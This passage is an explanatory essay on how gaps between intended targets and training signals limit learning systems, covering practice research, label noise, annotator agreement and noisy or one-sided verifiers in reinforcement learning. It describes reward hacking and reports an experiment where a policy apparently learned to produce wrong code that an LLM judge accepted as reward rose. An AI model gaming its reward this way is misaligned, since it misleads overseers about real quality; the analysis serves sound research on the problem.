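# Training without a defined target: how the specification of correct outputs limits learning systems

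## What the argument says, and what a target is

Machine learning is the practice of building programs that improve with experience rather than follow instructions a person wrote out in full. During training, the program repeatedly produces outputs, a person or another program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that later outputs score better. The *target* is the outputs or outcomes that people want, whether or not anyone has stated them. The *training signal* is the labels, rewards or ratings used to adjust the program. Writers in several fields have argued that the gap between the target and the training signal limits learning, and that more training cannot make up for a missing or bad definition of correct output.

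Some teachers change the proverb "practice makes perfect" to "practice makes permanent". Instructors tell of a police officer who practiced taking a gun from a partner and handed it back after every round so that they could go again. In a real struggle, the officer took the suspect's gun and then handed it back. The story may be embellished, but it illustrates the argument, because the drill reinforced everything the officer repeated, including returning the gun.

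### What research on human practice has found

Psychologists largely agree on when practice works. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in making decisions is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree, gave one account of those conditions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement fails, while Klein had spent much of his studying fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgements are good.

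They settled on two requirements. The environment has to supply valid cues, meaning signs that are actually associated with the outcome, and the person needs enough opportunity to learn them. Nobody has to be able to state the cues. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. A stock trader may put in as many hours as a fire commander but learn little from them, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. The same goes for long-range political forecasting, where experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

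Kahneman and Klein also report a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether experience had produced skill. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges did poorly. Auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor can be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Good feedback was one of the features that separated the two groups.

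The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these two kinds of setting "kind" and "wicked". According to *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on an education blog, feedback on performance is accurate and reliable in a kind domain, and absent or biased in a wicked one. The weather forecaster works in a kind domain. Hogarth's wicked example is an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. He had plenty of practice and feedback, but the feedback wrongly confirmed his intuitions.

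A larger body of data concerns how much of the difference in people's performance is explained by accumulated practice. The modern scientific form of the proverb goes back to a 1993 study of musicians by K. Anders Ericsson and two co-authors, in which the best violinists had accumulated more than 10,000 hours of deliberate practice by the age of 20 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018) corrected that paper, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the later figures.

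| Field | Share of variance explained, 2014 | Share as given in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

Macnamara et al. also sorted activities by how predictable the setting is while the performer plans and acts. Practice explained 24% of the variance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. These figures predate the correction, so their order is more reliable than the exact percentages.

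These data do not prove that practice needs a clear target. Predictability differs from clarity about the goal. A pilot in an emergency faces an unpredictable situation but knows very well what outcome everyone wants. The professions figure also rests on only seven effect sizes from 321 people. All of these results are correlations between people, and Hambrick and colleagues point out that training could produce huge gains in everybody and still explain little of the difference between one person and the next. In a classic experiment they describe, more than 200 hours of training raised the number of random digits a student could recall from 7 to 79.

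Two details bear on the argument. First, Macnamara et al. conjecture that one reason for the low figures in education and the professions may be that deliberate practice is less well defined there. Second, researchers disagree about what counts as practice. Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies as failing his criteria, although Hambrick and colleagues say he had earlier cited several of them to support his own position. In 1993, he and his co-authors had favoured learning through tasks chosen by a teacher, with a clear performance goal and immediate, informative feedback. If only that counts as practice, then the scientific version of "practice makes perfect" includes a target by definition.

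### How training changes a system

In a machine the dependence on feedback is easier to see, because the update is a formula.

Take a company that wants a filter for spam. It collects emails, and people label each one "spam" or "legitimate". An example is then a pair (x, y), where x is the email and y the label. The model has parameters, written θ, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, and from x it computes a probability that the email is spam. A *loss function* turns the prediction and the label into a penalty. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer. Training averages this loss, ℓ, over all n examples,

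L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; θ)]

and then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose the model gives 90% to "spam" for an email that is spam. If the label is "spam", the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and the step is small. If a clerk mislabeled the email "legitimate", the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3, and the step is large and makes the filter less likely to catch that sort of email. The formula uses the label y whether or not it matches what the email really was.

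*Reinforcement learning* suits tasks where nobody can supply the right action for each moment but somebody can score what happened. The system has a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in situation s. It acts and receives a number, the reward R. The simplest update is

θ ← θ + α R ∇ ln π(a | s)

which makes an action more probable when a positive reward followed it and less probable when a negative one did. Chess comes with an easy reward. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains that AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, scored plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. A self-driving car needs something closer to a carefully worded wish, in the same article's comparison: deliver the passenger promptly,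 obey every law, and weigh the value of human life appropriately. Nobody has a number for "appropriately".

Plenty of tasks are hard to specify and fairly easy to judge, and for these developers often ask people to compare. A person sees two outputs, A and B, for the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output, and it assigns each output a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted preference:

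P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%, and with equal scores it is 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by lowering the average of −ln P(chosen output preferred to rejected output). The reward model then scores the policy's outputs in place of a person, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise those scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model that training started with. Chatbot developers rely on this method. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes an early demonstration in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human comparisons between pairs of videos.

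The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change its predictions. Developers who have only comparisons can therefore learn which of two outputs people prefer, but not whether either is good.

A thought experiment shows what the three methods have in common. Two companies train email filters from the same starting parameters, using the same emails in the same order and the same random numbers, and happen to collect identical labels. One company wants to stop fraud, while the other wants to stop anything its customers find annoying. Their filters will end up with identical parameters. What the designers want can affect the result only through the training signal or through the choices they made before the first update about which model to start from and which inputs to use. Those earlier choices matter because a language model already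 trained on a great deal of human writing may already reflect some of what people want.

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, such as a robot that carries a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking anything. The *design specification* is the expression the designer writes down, such as a penalty for slowness plus a bonus for keeping a distance from other objects. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does. In the terms used above, the ideal specification is the target and the design specification supplies the signal.

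### The argument in steps

With these pieces the argument fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Once the designers have chosen a starting model and a set of inputs, training changes the system only through the training signal.
2. Repeated training makes the system better at producing outputs that score well on that signal.
3. A high-scoring output is a good output, by the standard of the target, only where signal and target rank outputs alike.
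4. Where nobody has defined the target, or somebody has defined it badly, signal and target will rank some outputs differently, and people lack a *ground truth* (a record of the correct output that they accept as settled) with which to find out which ones.

Training therefore brings the system closer to the target only as far as the signal tracks it. Past that point, the score can keep rising without the outputs improving.

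Premise 1 is true more or less by construction, as the formulas show, and premise 3 is close to a definition. Premise 2 is an empirical generalisation with exceptions, since training sometimes stalls, but a system that is bad at raising its score will also be slow to find the places where the score is misleading. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 4, where "some outputs" could mean a handful that the system never produces or most of what it does produce. Rudner and Toner observe that much of machine learning's progress in the decade before 2021 came on tasks with good-enough proxies. "Predict the next word of this text" is a poor definition of "give a sensible response to any request", but language models have made a lot of progress by training on it.

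People state the conclusion in two strengths. The strong version is that without a defined target there is no progress at all. This follows from the premises only if a signal can carry no information about a target nobody has defined. That assumption is false, because people can recognize a correct output without being able to define it, and their judgments can supply the signal. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without anyone being able to list the cues. People could compare the backflip videos without a mathematical definition of a backflip. Kahneman and Klein mention a word test in which people look for one word associated with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it.

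The strong version still has some force in the narrower set of cases where people could not recognise success either. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, an online post about training oneself to think better, argues for inventing better feedback loops even in confusing subjects. One commenter objects that a feedback loop requires you to know the goal, since it consists of a goal state, a way of checking for it and a way of moving towards it. The commenter adds that in the early days of a science you often don't know the goal. The post's partial answer is to practise on problems with clear solutions and test whether the skill carries over to murky ones, though its author says it is too early to tell whether that works.

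The modest version, which does follow from the premises, is that a system can make real progress at first but stops improving where signal and target diverge. Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool that Amazon built and trained on the résumés of people it had hired. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the signal rewarded resemblance to past hires. The two overlap, so a tool of this sort may well learn something useful. But the past hires were disproportionately men, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice. Imitating the same record more closely would only have reproduced the disparity more faithfully. Signal and target can diverge more dramatically through *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way that does not achieve what people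 meant the score to measure.

### Four things "undefined" can mean

People who call a target undefined may have any of four situations in mind. The argument applies to them unequally.

A target can be well defined but recorded incorrectly. For example, a child might learn the times tables from a sheet that lists 7 × 8 as 54. The correct answer exists and anyone can work it out, but the child has only the sheet. For learning, a correct answer that never reaches the learner is no more useful than one that doesn't exist.

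People may also know roughly what they want but be unable to measure it, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the target. Rudner and Toner give the example of managers who want employees to understand a topic and require them to attend a yearly session on it. Attendance is easier to measure than understanding, but employees mostly ignore the session. Even a fully accurate attendance register would not fix this, because it measures the wrong thing.

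In other cases people disagree. Two parents want their child to keep a tidy room, but one accepts clothes on a chair and the other considers them a mess. One parent praises the child on Monday, and the other scolds the child on Tuesday for the same room. Each parent applies their own standard correctly, but averaging their verdicts gives a rule that neither of them holds, such as allowing half the clothes on the chair.

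Sometimes there is no answer until somebody judges an actual output. A woman repainting her kitchen asks for "a warm white" without having a shade in mind. Seeing six patches on the wall helps her form a preference, and six others might have led her to a different shade. This is not a disagreement, since only one person is involved. A better questionnaire would not have revealed her preference either, because she had not yet formed one when she asked.

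You can tell the cases apart by asking what would settle a dispute over a single output. For a misprint, you look up the answer. For a proxy, you examine the real thing, in this case by asking the employees what they learned. With the parents, somebody has to decide whose standard counts. With the paint, you show her the wall and wait for her response.

Real tasks mix these cases. When a school marks essays, a clerk can mistype a grade, the marking scheme can reward features that only tend to accompany good writing, and two examiners can differ in taste. Occasionally an essay is so unusual that the examiners have to work out what they think of it.

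The argument applies most naturally to errors and proxies. In those cases there is a fact that the signal fails to match, so "closer to the target" has a plain meaning. Where people disagree, the phrase is incomplete until someone specifies whose target is meant. If a target forms only when someone judges the outputs, premise 3 needs rewording, because there is no ranking before the judgement for the signal to match. The judgement that goes into the training signal also helps determine which outputs are correct.

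### Targets that rules fix, and targets that only data fix

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) makes another distinction, which cuts across these four. For some problems, such as image and speech recognition, the solution is "only defined through data". Nobody has a rule for which arrangements of pixels make a cat. The correct label is roughly what people would call the picture, and a set of labelled pictures records those judgements. In deductive reasoning, by contrast, rules determine which responses to a well-formed question are correct. The rules of arithmetic, for example, determine the sum of two numbers of a thousand digits each, even if nobody has ever added them. A question may have many correct responses, since a proof can be written in many ways, but whether a response is correct does not depend on who judges it.

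A developer can improve a poor signal by generating unlimited correct examples and recomputing any suspicious label when rules define the target, but can only collect more judgements when data alone define it. In the second case, calling a label an error means that most people, or the people one trusts, would have labelled the picture differently.

It would be easy to conclude that a rule-defined target removes the limit. György and colleagues argue that it does not, given how people currently train. Ordinary statistical learning aims at a low *average* loss over some distribution μ of examples:

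L_μ(θ) = E[ℓ(Z, θ)], with the example Z drawn from μ

For any fixed θ, the average over n independent training examples lies within roughly 1/√n of this value, which is why a large sample is a good guide. *Exact learning*, a notion they take from the computer scientist Dana Angluin, asks for a low loss on *every* input:

L*(θ) = the supremum, over all inputs x, of the expected loss at x

Average loss on a training set can be far lower than the supremum of the loss, which is in effect the worst case. For example, a program that adds correctly unless a number has more than twenty digits has zero average loss on a training set of short sums, but it fails completely by the exact standard.

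György and colleagues cite experiments much like this. In 2024 work, researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on multi-digit addition or multiplication, and the models never performed perfectly on numbers longer than those in training. In a 2023 study, models answered perfectly on new reasoning problems from the same source as their training problems, but fell to chance level on problems from a different source. These systems are old by now, and György and colleagues concede that newer models often fix the particular failures people report. They considered it an open question whether the fixes address the underlying cause.

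In the addition experiments, the target was precisely defined and every label was correct, but the examples covered only short numbers. The training signal therefore couldn't distinguish the real rule from a shortcut that gives the same answers on short numbers but not on longer ones. So defining the target doesn't guarantee that a system will learn it. People also have to make the training signal reflect that definition for all the inputs they care about.

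The line between rules and data is not always clear. The rules of chess determine who has won but not which move was best. György and colleagues list navigating tax law among the uses of deductive reasoning. Much of tax law is arithmetic on stated thresholds, but when a statute allows "reasonable" expenses, a person has to judge what is reasonable.

### Programs whose correct output nobody can supply

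Software engineers ran into the same difficulty decades ago when testing hand-written programs. To test a program, you run it on some input and compare its output with the correct output. The source of the correct output is called a *test oracle*, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. For a payroll program, the oracle might be a clerk with a calculator. Working out the correct output for a given input is the *test oracle problem*, and for many programs it is harder than running the test.

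Elaine Weyuker's 1982 article *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* considers programs whose output cannot be checked for correctness, or can be checked only with impractical effort. Some programs are written because nobody knows the answer. Physicists, for example, would have little use for a simulation if they could say beforehand what it should output. For other programs, a person could check the result in principle, but doing so might take centuries.

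Testers have found substitutes, each with limitations. Weyuker proposed the *pseudo-oracle*, a second program written separately for the same job. If the two outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but if they agree, both may still contain the same mistake, especially when both programmers misread the same requirement. A *partial oracle* checks a property that any correct output must have. For example, a search engine should not return more results when a user narrows a query, even though nobody can say exactly which pages it should return. A violation proves a fault, but passing is only weak evidence that the program is correct. Testers also compare a new version of a program with the previous one, assuming the previous one was right, and treat a crash as a sign of trouble in nearly any program. If none of these checks is enough, they ask a person to judge the output.

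Much of this applies to learning systems. A person comparing two chatbot answers is a human oracle, and a reward model is a cheap copy of that oracle. A check that code runs without crashing is among the weakest oracles and among the easiest to turn into a reward. A tester with a partial oracle misses some faults, but testing doesn't change the program. When a developer uses the same oracle as a training signal, its results change the program thousands or millions of times. Faulty outputs that the oracle doesn't distinguish from sound ones get the same reward, so if they are easier to produce, the program will tend to drift towards them.

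## Random and systematic errors in the training signal

A training signal can contain a great many mistakes and still lead a system to the right answer, as long as the mistakes fall at random. Go back to the company that wants a spam filter, and suppose that a distracted clerk writes down the wrong label with probability h, whatever the email says. Take a rule for sorting emails that is truly wrong on a share e of them. The rule disagrees with the clerk's label either when the rule is right and the clerk slipped, with probability (1 − e)h, or when the rule is wrong and the clerk didn't slip, with probability e(1 − h). Adding the two gives

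measured error = (1 − e)h + e(1 − h) = h + e(1 − 2h)

If each email's label is flipped at random with probability h, a rule with true error e has an expected measured error of h + (1 − 2h)e. When h is below one half, a rule with a lower true error also has a lower expected measured error, so the best rule still ranks first. With h = 0.4, a perfect rule has an expected measured error of 40%, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of emails has an expected measured error of 42%.

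The noise shrinks the distance between the rules. Those two differ by ten percentage points in truth but by only two on the clerk's labels. Chance variation in an error measured on n emails falls roughly as 1/√n, so detecting a gap one fifth the size takes about 25 times as many emails. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved a general version in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). Suppose one of N candidate rules is exactly right, and the learner picks the rule that disagrees least with the labels. Then

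n = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2h)²]

examples are enough to bring its true error below ε, except with probability δ. With a thousand candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,100 examples at h = 0 and about 53,000 at h = 0.4, which is again 25 times as many. At h = 0.5 the denominator is zero and no amount of data helps, because the labels are coin tosses. (The factor of 25 compares two values of one formula. With perfectly clean labels a learner needs fewer examples than the formula says, since it can discard a rule at its first mistake.)

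Random errors do limit the measured score. If the company tests its filter on labels from the same clerk, a perfect filter will score 60%, and someone may conclude that it has stopped improving well short of its goal.

### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose the clerk is careful with everything except newsletters. The company regards newsletters as legitimate, but the clerk dislikes them and marks 70% of them as spam. If newsletters make up a tenth of the mail, only 7% of the labels are wrong, far fewer than before. But a learner that minimises its measured error will learn to classify newsletters as spam, because that rule disagrees with only 30% of the newsletter labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 70%.

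More data makes this worse. In a sample of ten newsletters, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones about 5% of the time, so the learner occasionally gets newsletters right by luck. With a hundred newsletters, that happens in fewer than one in ten thousand samples. This is a *systematic error*, which more data doesn't average out because it is in the same direction each time.

The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the errors harm learning. If a learner is flexible enough to treat each kind of input separately, what matters is whether the correct label is the most common one for that kind of input. If the clerk had marked only 30% of newsletters as spam, the errors would still be biased toward spam, but a learner with enough data would classify newsletters correctly. It would still overestimate the probability that a newsletter is spam, which matters if the company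 acts on that probability.

With more than two possible labels, the correct one can be the most common even when most labels are wrong. Suppose there are K classes and errors are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones. The correct label is then the most common as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. With ten classes and an error rate of 85%, the correct label appears 15% of the time and each wrong one about 9%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain neural networks can reach the best possible classification up to that threshold without special treatment of the noise. The proof applies as the amount of data grows without limit, and it requires errors to be spread evenly, which the clerk's errors are not.

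Experiments had already come close to the threshold. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one. The networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, about ten in every hundred were right by chance, so the networks learned from only about 11 correct labels for every 10 of each wrong one.

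The networks also still learned when the wrong labels were skewed towards easily confused classes, which fits the analysis above if the correct label was still the most common. They needed more data as the share of clean labels fell, but Rolnick and colleagues call the increase significant but manageable. The results were similar on CIFAR and ImageNet, two collections of photographs. These are old experiments on image classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to any learner that can find the most common label.

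### Is agreement between annotators a ceiling?

Annotators, the people who label data, often disagree with one another. Many researchers have treated the measured rate of agreement as an upper limit on machine performance. On this view, if two annotators agree on 70% of cases, no machine can be expected to agree with either of them more often than that.

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose annotators label a certain kind of sentence "positive" 80% of the time and "negative" 20% of the time, each deciding independently. Two annotators agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always answers "positive" agrees with each of them 80% of the time. The model's agreement is higher because it has averaged out the annotators' random errors, which affect both sides of a comparison between two people.

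Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, recount how people kept believing that machine performance cannot exceed the agreement between annotators. In 2017 Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen reported 20 systems, across six papers, that had done so. Neither they nor a professional literature search service could find evidence for the ceiling. By March 2022 their paper had only seven citations, and the claim was still appearing in prominent journals and university lectures. The mistaken belief also influenced data collection. In 2015 a group of researchers collected a new set of word-similarity judgements partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on the old sets.

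Richie and colleagues then simulated the situation. In their first experiment, two annotators labelled items that differed only in a number x, each giving a positive label with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 items used to train a simple statistical model, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.58 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed positives against false ones. The model's agreement with them averaged 0.67. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

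In their second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied the annotators' consistency, let them have different thresholds for a positive label, and let them use a second piece of information that the model never saw. In some runs they also made the model's answers random. The model fell short of the annotators' agreement in 8 of the 54 combinations. In all eight, the annotators had information that the model lacked, and in seven the model's answers were random. In one combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between the annotators, slightly different thresholds and a little missing information, the model still exceeded the annotators' agreement.

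Differences between the annotators widened the model's lead, because the model learned a threshold between theirs and so was closer to each of them than they were to each other. But this lead only measures agreement with the annotators. If one of their two thresholds was right, the model's compromise is wrong, and if there was no right threshold, the annotators' disagreement isn't error and needs separate treatment.

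Agreement still correlated with the model's performance (0.48 across the simulations in the first experiment), so low agreement is a reason to expect a low score. A model that lacks relevant information may well do worse than people.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's accuracy against the pooled labels of several annotators can be a lower bound on its true accuracy. No such bound can hold where annotators share a mistake. If every clerk in the company disliked newsletters and labelled them spam, a filter that copied their pooled labels would score 100% but still misclassify newsletters.

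### When the verifier makes mistakes

In reinforcement learning, errors enter through the reward. A *verifier* is a program or model that marks an output as passing or failing, such as a set of tests that runs code and compares the results with the expected ones. Verifiers can reject correct outputs and pass incorrect ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares answers as text. It may reject 1/e² − 1/6 because the answer key has (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. Tests of code more often make the opposite error, passing a program that fails on an input nobody tried.

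Let p be the policy's accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are correct. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of correct answers that the verifier passes, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, then

expected reward = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p(TPR − FPR)

Suppose TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.2. As accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected reward rises from 0.41 to 0.83. The reward overstates accuracy at the low end and understates it at the high end, but it rises whenever accuracy does, so training a policy to increase the reward will also improve its accuracy. The spam calculation is the special case in which the verifier is wrong at the same rate h in both directions, and the formula becomes h + p(1 − 2h).

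All of this assumes that the two error rates stay fixed as the policy changes. But FPR can change, because it is an average over the wrong answers that the policy currently gives. Suppose the verifier always passes one kind of wrong answer and always catches the rest. If accuracy stays at 0.3 but the policy shifts its wrong answers towards the kind that passes, until FPR is 0.8, the expected reward is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.83. Tripling accuracy at the original FPR would have earned the same reward. Training can therefore make the policy produce more of the mistakes that the verifier passes.

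### Experiments with noisy verifiers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed how training should proceed with a verifier like this under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method in which the policy gives several answers to the same problem and each answer's reward counts only relative to the others. In their analysis, the direction of training depends only on the sign of TPR − FPR. When the difference is positive, correct answers become more common until they take over. When it is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. A smaller positive difference slows training without changing where it ends, so a difference of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a difference of 1.

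In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model scored about 12.8% on held-out problems.

| Wrong answers passed (FPR) | Correct answers passed (TPR) | TPR − FPR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
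| 20% | 90% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 30% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The verifier in the second row, the case worked above, kept nearly three quarters of the gain that perfect verdicts produced. When the difference was below zero, the model collapsed, as predicted. Two verifiers had the same difference of 0.3, but the one that passed too many wrong answers did worse than the one that rejected too many right ones. The runs stopped while noisy training was still behind clean training, so the experiment doesn't show that it eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues also held the error rates fixed, and they note that in practice the rates may drift as the policy and the verifier change together.

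A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. One replaces the reward r with a value that is right on average, which for a pass-or-fail verifier must be (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). If the verifier passes 90% of correct answers (TPR) and 20% of wrong ones (FPR), a pass counts as about 1.14 and a fail as about −0.29, so correct answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. The other correction needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers, and it was more stable when the noise was heavy. Both improved training, with artificial noise and with the errors of real verifiers. But to estimate the rates, somebody has to know which answers were correct, at least for a sample, and has to keep checking if the rates change.

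Plesner and colleagues trained without any correction. Their main experiments used Qwen3 8B, a somewhat larger model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and evaluated it on 90 others. With a chosen probability, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers to the same problem. Late in training, the model scored 0.890 with clean tests. Its score was within one percentage point of that at every noise level they tried up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower from 40% on. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so these margins are uncertain.

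Reversing the results for a whole group of answers is a mild form of noise. It reverses the ranking of the answers, so if it happens with probability h < 1/2, the average policy gradient is (1 − 2h) times the noise-free one and still points in the right direction. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed results for individual answers or individual tests, 10% noise lowered the 8B model's score by two to four points by the end of training, though they did only two runs for each.

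They also redrew the noise each time a problem came up, whereas an error in an answer key persists, so training rewards the same mistake again. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion in its title, and it studies persistent errors. In one condition the answer key contains wrong answers generated by a model, and in another it contains random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as answers to competition mathematics problems. These should have different effects. A policy will rarely produce the random number, so it will mostly earn no reward and learn nothing from such a problem. But it may well give the same wrong answer as another model, and training then reinforces that answer. The paper also rechecks that the generated answers are wrong, because labels that are correct by accident would make noise look less harmful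 than it is.

Plesner and colleagues came closest to studying a persistent error when they replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a judge of 4 billion, the score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct code they saw, but a larger share of the code that the smaller one passed was wrong. They ran each judge only once, and the two curves come from different sets of problems, so the results are weak evidence about the cause. The decline is what one would expect if the policy had learned to write wrong code that the judge accepts. Plesner and colleagues say that they have not shown robustness to persistent biases.

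### Verifiers that only catch errors

Many checks that are easy to run are partial oracles, like those that software testers use, whose rejections are reliable but whose passes are not. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call such verifiers one-sided and measured several before any training. When Qwen3-4B attempted the programming problems in a collection called TACO, the public tests caught 88% of its wrong programs and never rejected a correct one, but 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. Those figures imply that only about 6% of the attempts were correct, so the wrong programs that passed outnumbered the correct ones. When the model was asked to look for errors in its own answers to olympiad problems, mostly in mathematics, it caught only 12.5% of the wrong answers, although 95.8% of the answers it rejected were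 wrong.

The TACO tests are an excellent verifier by the formula, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.12. Xu and colleagues object that the false positive rate rises during training as the policy learns to satisfy the partial checks, which they argue makes corrections based on measured error rates unreliable.

Their method therefore never rewards an answer for passing. The policy gives 16 answers to a problem, and training makes the rejected ones less likely. For a rejected answer y to problem x, let Δ be the logarithm of its probability under the current policy minus the logarithm of its probability under a fixed reference model. The penalty is

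(2/β) ln(1 + exp(βΔ))

where β is a positive constant that sets how sharply the penalty tapers off. The penalty pushes hard while the answer is as likely as it was under the reference model, and hardly at all once the answer has become much rarer. The method then multiplies the penalty by the share of the 16 answers that passed. If four passed, the weight is a quarter. If none passed, the weight is zero, because 16 failures give no indication of which answers should become more likely instead.

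Xu and colleagues trained two models on five collections of problems in code, logic and mathematics, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. Qwen3-4B averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after ordinary GRPO and 52.9% with the new method. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. The new method scored highest in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the olympiad problems, where the verifier caught the fewest errors and so left the method with the least to learn from.

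With a single attempt per problem, GRPO did better than the new method. On CodeContests, a collection of competition programming problems, Qwen3-4B solved 25.0% at the first attempt before training, 37.2% after GRPO and 26.9% after the new method. On LiveCodeBench, another collection, the new method slightly lowered the model's single-attempt score. With 512 attempts on CodeContests, the new method raised the share of problems solved from 51.1% to 67.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%.

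Rewarding answers that passed only a partial check still made the model better at its first try, and learning only from detected errors preserved a wider range of solutions. The usefulness of that range depends on whether anyone can pick the correct program out of the 512. That requires a complete check, which the developer in this setting doesn't have.

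## What training does when the score is only a proxy

Training can steer a policy towards the mistakes that a proxy verifier accepts. A verifier that scored nearly all of the policy's outputs accurately before training can therefore be wrong about most of its outputs afterwards.

### How a small flaw grows

Suppose a verifier passes each correct answer with 90% probability, always passes one kind of wrong answer, and fails all other wrong answers. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, as before, a policy that is always right scores 0.9 on average, while one that always gives that kind of wrong answer scores 1.

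Training doesn't jump straight to the second policy. Say that at the start 60% of answers are correct, 2% are wrong but pass, and 38% are wrong and fail. The penalty for straying from the starting policy usually depends on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a weight τ on the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against penalty is

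π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y and r(y) is its expected reward. The smaller τ is, the harder training pushes.

| Weight on the penalty (τ) | Correct | Wrong but passes | Wrong and fails | Expected score | Answers marked incorrectly |
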